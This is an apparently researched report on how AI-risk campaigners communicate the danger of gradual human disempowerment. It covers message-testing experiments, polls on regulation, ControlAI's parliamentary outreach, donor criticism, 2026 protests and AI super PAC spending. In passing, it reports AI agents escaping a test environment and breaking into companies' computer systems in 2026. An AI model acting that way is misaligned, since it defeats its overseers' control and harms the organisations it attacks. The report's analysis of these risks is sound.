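Engagious also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had scored poorly because users did not feel any dumber. Its replacement, the claim that AI is dehumanising, scored much better, particularly with liberals. However, the firm changed several parts of the script at once and did not randomly assign people to the old and new versions, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one change. The summary also does not give group sizes or name a sponsor, so it is more useful as a source of ideas than as a measurement.

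People rejected a claim that they were gradually losing their own abilities because they had not noticed any loss, though they readily believed that children were being affected. They would probably reject a claim that they were gradually losing influence for the same reason.

The most extensive work on explaining AI's social effects barely addresses this. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate about social problems, draws on research with 8,255 people in the United States. Its main evidence comes from three online experiments with 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message and others went straight to the questions, and the researchers compared the groups' understanding of AI and support for policies to prevent harm. All the messages were about what AI is and the bias it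 can contain. The last experiment ended in the month of the pause letter, before most of the public argument about extinction.

One metaphor the institute tried out in interviews nevertheless comes close to describing gradual disempowerment. It compared AI to a saw that cuts a groove for society's decisions. If the saw is set up slightly wrong, the groove goes further off course as it gets longer, so people must correct it early and often. The institute was talking about biased data, but the metaphor would also suit an agency that gives more decisions to software each year and finds it harder to change direction.

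### Parts of a slow danger, tested separately

No published experiment appears to have tested a warning about gradual disempowerment itself. The table shows how close the main studies came.

| Study | Participants | Response measured | Closest subject to gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Choice between messages | Lost jobs |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Willingness to act, and signatures in total | Lost jobs and relationships |
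| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians | Policy opinions, willingness to sign, and signatures in total | Lost jobs |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 Americans | Worry and policy opinions | Lost jobs |
| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 Americans | Perceived risk, policy opinions and intentions | AI escaping control |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 Americans, of whom 97 read a warning | Views on AI | Loss of human control |
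| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people at one event | Estimated probability and priority | Severe disempowerment, merged with extinction |
| Engagious | Four kinds of focus group | Reactions to a script | Dehumanisation, and people using AI to control others |
| FrameWorks Institute | 8,255 Americans | Understanding and policy opinions | Biased automated decisions |

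Even when a survey asks about losing control to AI, its questions usually don't measure concern about gradual disempowerment. One of the statements that Hou and colleagues used to measure fear of losing control is that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Managers at the benefits agency could turn their software off whenever they liked, but they would have nobody to decide claims the next morning. At Harvard, a participant who answered 70% might have been thinking of extinction, of a comfortable future without influence, or of both, and the survey can't distinguish between these.

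None of these experiments shows whether people follow the argument that Kulveit and colleagues make from losing work to losing influence, or whether they care about losing influence once they do. The good results for messages about jobs are the most tempting to apply to this argument because it begins with job loss, but people who find those messages compelling are probably thinking about pay and self-respect.

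Extrapolating from tests of other messages allows some cautious predictions. A warning about the gradual disempowerment of humanity would probably do about as badly as one about extinction, since it is at least as abstract and has no victims. The slowness of the threat might weaken the warning less than campaigners fear, because nearer dates had little effect in Menon and Zhang's work. Campaigners would seem to have the best chance if they described one institution and one lost ability, such as a benefits office where nobody can explain or reverse a decision any longer. Such a message would have some of the advantages of one about a data centre, which is local and has somebody in charge.

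A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could divide people into four groups. Two would read accounts of the benefits agency, one focused on the staff's lost ability to decide claims and the other on lost jobs. The third group would read a warning about extinction, and the fourth an article on something else. Researchers could then offer everyone real petitions for different remedies, such as money for retraining, a ban on superintelligence, or a rule that the agency must keep enough people who can decide claims. Counting the signatures on each petition would show whether a warning made people act and which remedies they supported.

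The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If 3% of people sign, as in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, each group would need about 5,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. If signing were easy enough that a quarter did it, each group would need about 1,250 people to detect a rise to 30%. A trial on that scale would be expensive but possible. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 of its $52,750 total for recruiting participants in both countries.

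### Whether a campaign about jobs would win the right policy

If the rankings are correct, campaigners who talk about jobs, children and data centres may get more people to act but still win a policy that doesn't address the loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Pressure on behalf of children might lead only to age limits for chatbots or content warnings, which could satisfy the public without making the state any better able to govern AI. Companies might also portray the whole campaign as a moral panic.

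They hope that worries about AI might merge into a single cause, as worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into environmentalism. A law prompted by a chatbot's part in a suicide could require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophes. Britain's Online Safety Act is some evidence for this. The death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had seen a lot of self-harm material on social media, helped bring about the Act, which covers many other online harms and which ministers have since extended to AI chatbots.

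This hope is reasonable for an acute catastrophe but much weaker for gradual disempowerment, because every measure on the list, like the state laws on frontier AI, applies to developers and their products, not to the agencies that use them. Safety tests and audits might even speed up the handover by giving managers more reason to trust the model. The Online Safety Act has likewise expanded by adding new kinds of harm that an online service can do to its users.

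Participants in the focus groups supported all six policies that Engagious described to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, incident reports, an emergency off switch, export controls on chips and a greater say for residents over data centres. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but accepted particular rules. If this holds more widely, campaigners might not have to persuade people that humanity could lose its influence before asking for a rule that would help to prevent it. However, none of the six policies would have affected the benefits agency.

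Whether a campaign about jobs has this defect depends on what the campaigners demand. If the caseworkers' union asked for retraining and generous redundancy pay, the agency could grant both and continue the handover. The union could instead ask the legislature to set a minimum number of staff who regularly decide claims. Members would have much the same reason to sign either way, but only the second demand would keep people in the agency who could do the work without the software.

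## How far the public and legislators believe the campaigners

People can agree with a warning without trusting, or even knowing of, the group that gives it. A voter may want strict rules on AI because of a film, a chatbot that misled her or a colleague who lost his job. Pollsters have often asked about rules on AI but hardly ever about the campaigners who call for them. The evidence that the public accepts the warning is therefore much better than the evidence that it believes the campaigners.

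### What people say about rules on AI

Polls with quite different sponsors have found that large majorities in the United States and Britain want laws on AI. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 97% of Americans wanted some rules on AI safety, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for regulation. The Special Competitive Studies Project is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so it had little reason to exaggerate public support for caution.

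*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) uses a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults in Britain from December 2025. Philanthropists paid for the work, and Stone writes that no funder influenced it. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) uses an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, conducted on 10 and 11 June. The institute, which favours regulation, wrote the questions and ran the survey itself.

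| Poll | Position offered | In favour | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | – |
| Stone, UK, 2025 | "We need strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure", rather than trusting companies | 85% | 10% |
| Stone, UK, 2025 | Government power to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, rather than voluntary safety measures | 78% | about 10% |
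| AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | Required government review of the most capable models, rather than voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, rather than no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | The same ban, rather than mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
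| AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% |

The 78% support for mandatory standards in the American poll is less impressive than it looks, because the alternative offered to respondents made only users responsible for anything illegal. The choice between required and voluntary review is closer to the real argument in Washington, and a smaller majority, 65%, favored required review.

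Several campaign groups want to stop companies from building more powerful AI, but public support for this depends heavily on the alternative. People prefer a temporary ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but they prefer mandatory standards to a ban by a similar margin. Yet 82% agree that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can control it, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute asks for. The question format explains part of this gap, because some people agree with almost any statement they read. Stone made his respondents choose between pairs of opposing statements for this reason. Others may assume that mandatory standards would achieve the same thing as a ban. A legislator could fairly conclude that voters want binding rules, but not that they agree with the campaigners on a ban.

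Polls not sponsored by campaigners show that the public has become more pessimistic about AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years. By contrast, the AI Policy Institute found that voters under 35 were the least worried about AI's growth, with 41% more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. These findings are compatible, since a student may expect fewer jobs and still enjoy using the tools.

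### Whether the issue changes votes

Respondents can say they support a rule without having to do anything about it. Salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, is harder to measure. On salience, the AI Policy Institute reports that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue than it is today, but a respondent could predict that without ever intending to vote on the issue.

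Stone has somewhat better evidence. He divides the British public into six groups by attitude. In the two groups that are most politically volatile and most in favour of strong laws, 57% and 53% had signed a petition in the past year, but the petitions could have been about anything. In the only group that leans towards innovation, 45% had taken no political action at all. Stone also argues that anxiety about AI is changing the electoral map, because voters who have left the Labour Party worry about it more than those who have stayed. But people who have given up on a government are probably gloomier about many things, so AI may not be the reason they left.

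The clearest jump in AI's salience came in September 2026, and no campaign group started it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, as reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) credits his posts with 173 million views and reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's salience rose more in a week than in the previous year. The Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), attributes the surge to Coxon and to AI company chief executives who then called for a slowdown.

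Campaigners had been making much the same warning since 2023. Coxon gave up his job at a leading company, the kind of sacrifice that Bawn lists as a reason to believe a source. The chief executives, like those who signed the 2023 statement, appeared to be speaking against their commercial interest. Even so, politicians were slow to respond. On 19 September, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither American party was willing to exploit the widespread mistrust of AI companies before the November elections.

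### Whom people trust to speak about AI

No published poll appears to have measured public trust in the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI, PauseAI or any similar group. Academic work on the subject also tends to leave campaigners out. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, examines trust in governments, companies and AI systems.

Surveys about trust in other groups give some idea of how hard it is for the campaigners to be believed. For *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), Washington AI Network asked Americans whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. Independent scientists came first, with 54% trusting them "a lot" or "some", followed by the general public (47%), state governments (41%) and Congress (36%). Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all.

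Stone asked Britons whether they viewed various institutions favourably and subtracted the unfavourable answers from the favourable ones. Independent regulators scored +26, civil liberties groups and trade unions +15 each, AI companies −24 and business lobby groups −34. The UK AI Security Institute scored −8, but 54% of people had no opinion of it. If most people have no opinion of a government institute, they are unlikely to have a settled view of ControlAI, and a poll about the campaigners might get mostly "don't know" answers.

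An unknown group has no public reputation to lose, and it can ask an audience to trust the scientists it quotes rather than the group itself. ControlAI takes this approach with legislators as well.

### What British parliamentarians signed

ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians individually in late 2024. It briefed them on the risk of extinction from AI and asked them to publicly support its short *Campaign Statement*. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives have called this risk a global priority. It also says that specialised AI brings benefits, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

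Signing the text requires little trust in ControlAI, because the first part is a fact about what other people have said and the last repeats a commitment in Labour's 2024 manifesto. The text also omits the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI demands on its home page, so a cautious peer could sign it and still oppose a ban. Signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, who also signed PauseAI's letter about Google.

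The fullest account of the campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They report that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 46 of those at Westminster were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, and the rest were peers. About three staff did the work, in more than 160 meetings.

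Roughly half of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support its campaign signed afterwards, which is a high rate for a subject that most of them had probably never discussed with a constituent. Politicians who accept a cold invitation to discuss extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore it, so ControlAI should not expect the same rate from the rest of Parliament.

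lgonza compares the campaign with eight others, including the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to get a climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI's British supporters have sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten of its signatures. Its other supporters mostly signed because of a conversation or an approach from staff, and may feel little pressure from voters to do more. Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI had this weakness in mind when they argued that a convinced legislator can still do nothing.

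### What has changed in British law

The campaign has led to two non-binding debates in the House of Lords but has so far changed no law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity. The amendment, drafted with the group's input and co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. According to lgonza, the Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

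Stone observed in June that the government had still introduced no AI bill, despite the manifesto. Ministers respond that existing rules are sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers were asking the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat, so the campaign was still trying to establish that a problem existed.

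Ministers hear much more from the industry than from campaigners. lgonza used official disclosures to count at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one. The comparison is a little unfair, because ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers and ministers are supposed to meet companies. But backbenchers don't write the government's bills, and winning over more of them might not change the advice ministers receive.

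The statement that the parliamentarians signed also offers no support to anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. It credits specialised AI with improving "growth, innovation, and public services", so the benefits agency could cite it in its own defence.

### Legislators and officials in North America

ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In about nine months, lgonza reports, it briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in over 90 offices, with little more than one full-time worker. One employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers, and several hearings on superintelligence followed. ControlAI now says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers across four countries. These figures measure access, since an office may accept a meeting out of courtesy or to find out what a lobby wants.

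Sitting members of Congress have said a lot about AI, but public statements assessing the campaign groups themselves are hard to find. The executive branch has been blunter. Johnston records that in September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Surveys of officials are no more help on this point. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before most of the campaigning. A majority favoured government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Officials who feel poorly informed have good reason to welcome a briefing, but they are badly placed to tell whether the person briefing them is exaggerating.

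### Effective altruism and the donors

Effective altruism is a movement that studies how people can do the most good with their money and time. In the 2010s, many of its members concluded that advanced AI was among the greatest dangers, and donors close to the movement have since paid for much of the work on AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, became the largest of these donors through the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation has supported the Center for AI Safety. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

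Critics say this money has manufactured a consensus. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares the field to the disinformation specialists who advised social media companies, and it regards those specialists as censors. It describes "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who use ties to government and industry to become overseers of AI. Its targets include METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, whose chief executive has argued for open borders.

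Someone's views on immigration have no bearing on whether a test of an AI model is sound, so that part of the charge is weak. The part about concentrated funding is largely true. Olson's theory gives the campaigners their best reply. If people who share a diffuse interest rarely pay to defend it, a few rich donors may be the only ones who will. That explains why the money comes from so few people, but the groups may still be reluctant to annoy their donors. The donors' investments are more awkward for the campaigners than any philosophy, because Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, were both early investors in Anthropic.

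Johnston tried to find out who was spreading these accusations. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the left. All nine became much more common after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups, though some had no known links to any of them.

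Johnston runs the Midas Project, which scrutinises AI companies, so he has a stake in the dispute. He concedes that the safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. His findings suggest that part of the backlash is organised, but an accusation may be true regardless of who pays to spread it.

### Anthropic's support for Public First

Public First, which backs candidates who favour regulation, is more exposed to the suspicion that a large company is paying for rules that it can easily meet and smaller rivals can't. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes Public First as "Anthropic-backed" and reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have also given money to the safety side.

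Supporters can answer that the heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to the largest developers, which include Anthropic itself but not start-ups. The other side also has industry money, since Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, the main super PAC opposed to regulation.

Neither answer makes Public First independent. Laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks add little work for a company that already publishes one, and they oblige its competitors to do the same. Cameron and Gordon want voters to be suspicious of engineers who always give the nation's bridges failing grades. Legislators should be just as suspicious of Public First's advice and check the evidence behind it. That suspicion does not automatically extend to groups that take no money from AI companies, although opponents often describe them all as one network.

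### Alarming forecasts and the fear of violence

Critics call campaigners alarmist partly because of the dates they give. Campaigners who say that AI may kill everyone by 2027 will look foolish if it doesn't, and they may find that nobody listens when they give another date.

Campaigners can reply that events have confirmed some of their warnings. Their fear that AI agents might escape a test environment sounded like speculation until some did so in 2026. Johnston reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories endorsed developing ways to pace frontier AI, and that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea in September. These events make loss of control much harder to dismiss as fantasy, but they do not establish how likely extinction is. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time for the result to be useful.

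The fear of violence is based on the movement's fringe, mainly on Stop AI's break with Sam Kirchner. Stop AI warned the police, which is a good defence of its conduct, but a group that tells thousands of strangers they will soon die cannot know what each of them will conclude. Warning about gradual disempowerment is less dangerous, because someone who thinks that people are losing influence over many years, with no single culprit, has little reason to believe that attacking one office would help.

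### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to appeal to investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and reject what they call its reckless attempt to amass power.

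The statement is some evidence against the claim that the safety groups are a front for Anthropic. The heads of the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, Evitable, Humans in Control and Irreplaceable all signed it. They attacked Anthropic, which markets itself as the most careful AI company, at the time most likely to embarrass it. Some of them work in a field where Anthropic's employees and early investors are important donors, so the attack could hurt their funding.

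Public First is not on the list, and neither of the former members of Congress who founded it is among the roughly 90 people named on the website. Either could have signed without being named there, since the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories are unusually varied. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement. The statement's wording helped attract this range of people. It accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can read as a complaint about too much regulation. In its separate announcement, the Center for AI Safety said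 that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills and in February had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A signatory could agree with either complaint and reject the other.

Some people who are independent of Anthropic have ties to its competitors. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has advised Elon Musk's company xAI, and one of xAI's co-founders signed. The preamble says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but the signatories condemn only Anthropic. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion from investors.

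So the statement refutes the crudest version of the charge, that Anthropic controls these groups. It is less relevant to whether their donors influence them, and irrelevant to whether their forecasts are right.

### Who would be believed about a slow loss of influence

The campaigners have earned most of their credibility by warning early about what AI systems might do. Many of their best-known allies are computer scientists, who can explain why an agent might escape from a test. The warning about gradual disempowerment raises other questions, such as whether a benefits agency could still decide claims without its software. That depends on staffing, training and public administration, about which Geoffrey Hinton has no special knowledge. An incident that proved the campaigners right about escaping agents would not show that they were right about the benefits agency, but a failed prediction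 of catastrophe might still discredit what they said about it.

The British public already believes part of the warning about gradual disempowerment. In Stone's survey, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and far more people expected it to harm individual freedoms than to help them. But government services, where the agency's handover would take place, were one of only five areas out of eighteen where more people expected AI to do good than harm, by three percentage points.

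Trade unions would notice gradual disempowerment first, and in Britain more people view them favourably than unfavourably. Stone tested five messages and found that the most persuasive named a particular actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. A union could name the agency, the skills lost there and a minimum number of caseworkers. But unions exist to protect jobs, so when they warn that an agency is losing its ability to decide claims, managers can answer that unions would say this anyway.

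Economists have less at stake. They can measure labour's share of GDP and the share of taxes that comes from work, and anyone can check their figures. Many of them expect people to keep finding jobs, so they may well contradict the campaigners. If an economist who had expected workers to adapt later reported that labour's share was falling permanently, a legislator would learn more from that than from another letter by people who had predicted the fall.

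The last step of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues is that governments will stop listening to people they no longer need. Political scientists could test this by comparing public opinion with policy, as they already do, but such studies need years of data and would probably confirm a change long after it began. Auditors could report a change sooner if a legislature told them what to count.

The campaigners could still be useful by bringing these witnesses to legislators. ControlAI has shown that a few people can get appointments with more than a hundred politicians. The signatories of the statement on Anthropic include the economist Oliver Hart and the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, but that statement is a complaint about one company. For the benefits agency, ControlAI would do better to bring a caseworker and an auditor who could say how many of the staff can still decide a claim.

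## Marches, elections, incidents and bills in 2026

ControlAI did most of its work in private meetings. In 2026, other campaigners marched and put money into the American midterm elections to show politicians that voters cared about AI. That summer, AI agents broke into several companies' computer systems. Governments in Britain and the United States then began to promise or propose further action, and the order of events gives some idea of why.

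### From King's Cross to Downing Street

On 28 February PauseAI UK and a new group called Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which panels of ordinary people would decide how AI should develop. PauseAI called on the companies' chief executives to say publicly that they would support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle.

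Estimates of the crowd differ by a factor of ten or more. Transformer and *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's review of its own work, both put it at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a public discussion afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer wrote that she had marched with "thousands of other people". The figure of 300 is the most credible because PauseAI had an incentive to publish a higher one. Even 300 was about four times the turnout at PauseAI's largest earlier protest.

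Many of the marchers had come for reasons other than extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators complained that AI companies had taken artists' work to replace them. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that it was time to slow down. That demand was vague enough for everyone to share, but a minister who wanted to satisfy the marchers would not have known whether to restrain OpenAI, refuse permission for a data centre or pay the illustrators.

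PauseAI gained far more supporters in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days, having read about AI agents hacking companies and the danger of extinction. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, recalled a 2023 protest attended only by him and the organiser. On 15 September he led a demonstration at the gates of Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links the demonstration to a warning by Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

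Two days later, campaigners held a rally called Stop the AI Race outside a large technology conference in San Francisco. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people, even though Coxon's resignation had just put AI in the news and San Francisco is the industry's home. Signing up online takes almost no effort, so PauseAI's tens of thousands of new names are a poor guide to how many people would turn up.

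### The walkout and the winter marches

Irreplaceable tried to reach people through organisations they already belonged to. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched it in August to give voice to anxiety and anger about AI and to press Congress for a law. It first listed 18 partners for its 20 October walkout, and later 22. They included two AI safety groups, Evitable and Humans in Control, and much larger bodies such as Women's March and Public Citizen. The walkout's demand was a freeze on AI development while the public and Congress decided on rules.

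Activists rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses. In Boston, speakers planned to talk about jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every rally had been that size, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide, though other cities may well have had larger turnouts. The 22 partner organisations evidently did not bring all their members, but a Tuesday walkout is harder to attend than a Saturday march.

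Irreplaceable compared the walkout with the march of 12 June 1982, when about a million people in New York demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons. It credited the marchers with making Washington and Moscow step back from the brink. The history is less encouraging, because neither government adopted a freeze and their first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles came five years later. But most of the US states that held a referendum on a freeze in 1982 approved it, so politicians could see that the idea had support among voters as well as marchers.

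London's crowds kept growing. On 21 November PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street. The Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported hundreds of marchers in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the number at around 1,000, which probably came from the organisers. On 5 December Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds more along the same route behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

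| Date in 2026 | Place | Organisers | Best estimate of turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and partners | About two dozen in San Francisco |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI | Several hundred, perhaps 1,000 |
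| 5 December | London | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in February but led separate marches two weeks apart in the winter. Pull the Plug invited anyone concerned about AI, but its sign-up form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, offered only climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, so someone worried about extinction would have had to tick "Other".

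Da Rui and Fournes want protests to convince legislators that voters care. Britain has 650 constituencies, so even 1,000 marchers would average fewer than two per MP. A legislator would have learned more about how many voters care from the American elections.

### What the AI super PACs spent

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 3 November midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Reporters published very different totals for the networks' spending, mostly because they counted different things.

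| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races | White's tracker, quoted by Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both AI networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $21.3 million | Both networks, for and against Alex Bores | Sledge |
| About $23 million | Both networks, for and against Alex Bores | Stan |
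| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election only | Stan |

The cryptocurrency industry accounts for most of the largest figure. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts its share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The figures for Bores in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) differ slightly, perhaps because Sledge used records available before the election and Stan wrote two days after it.

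Subtracting primary spending from the $79 million leaves about $28 million for the general election. Leading the Future accounts for roughly $10 million of that, and Public First probably for much of the rest, although White may also have counted smaller groups. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. The $79 million spent on Congress includes Public First's spending, so Leading the Future must have spent a good deal on other things, such as state races, staff and general advertising.

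### Bores's defeat and the swing to the Democrats

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

Leading the Future got the result it paid for, and a state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill might now expect an $8 million campaign against them. But Bores had nearly twice as much outside money on his side, so money alone does not explain his defeat. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district will have a representative who supports it. The primary is much better evidence of the risks of being an AI law's best-known author than of whether voters wanted the law.

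Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own candidates had not done well either. Bores, on whom it had spent the most, had already lost, and Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive seat was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

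An overall win rate would make either network look much better. White illustrates this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. White found that the AI super PACs also won the safe races, but that most of the money they spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

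Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost whatever they thought about AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped the Democrats. South Carolina had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998, and Andrews made data centres part of her campaign, so Chow may be right about that race. But if opinions on AI had decided the close seats, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. Most candidates in both groups lost. The comparison is rough, because there were few races and each network chose where to spend, but it suggests that party mattered more than opinions on AI.

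Leading the Future stayed out of most close races in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. One of them, Rick Claypool, works for Public Citizen, a partner in the October walkout. But White describes giving to safe candidates as a standard way to reward friends in Congress, and an industry might do it even if its products were popular. In October, though, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

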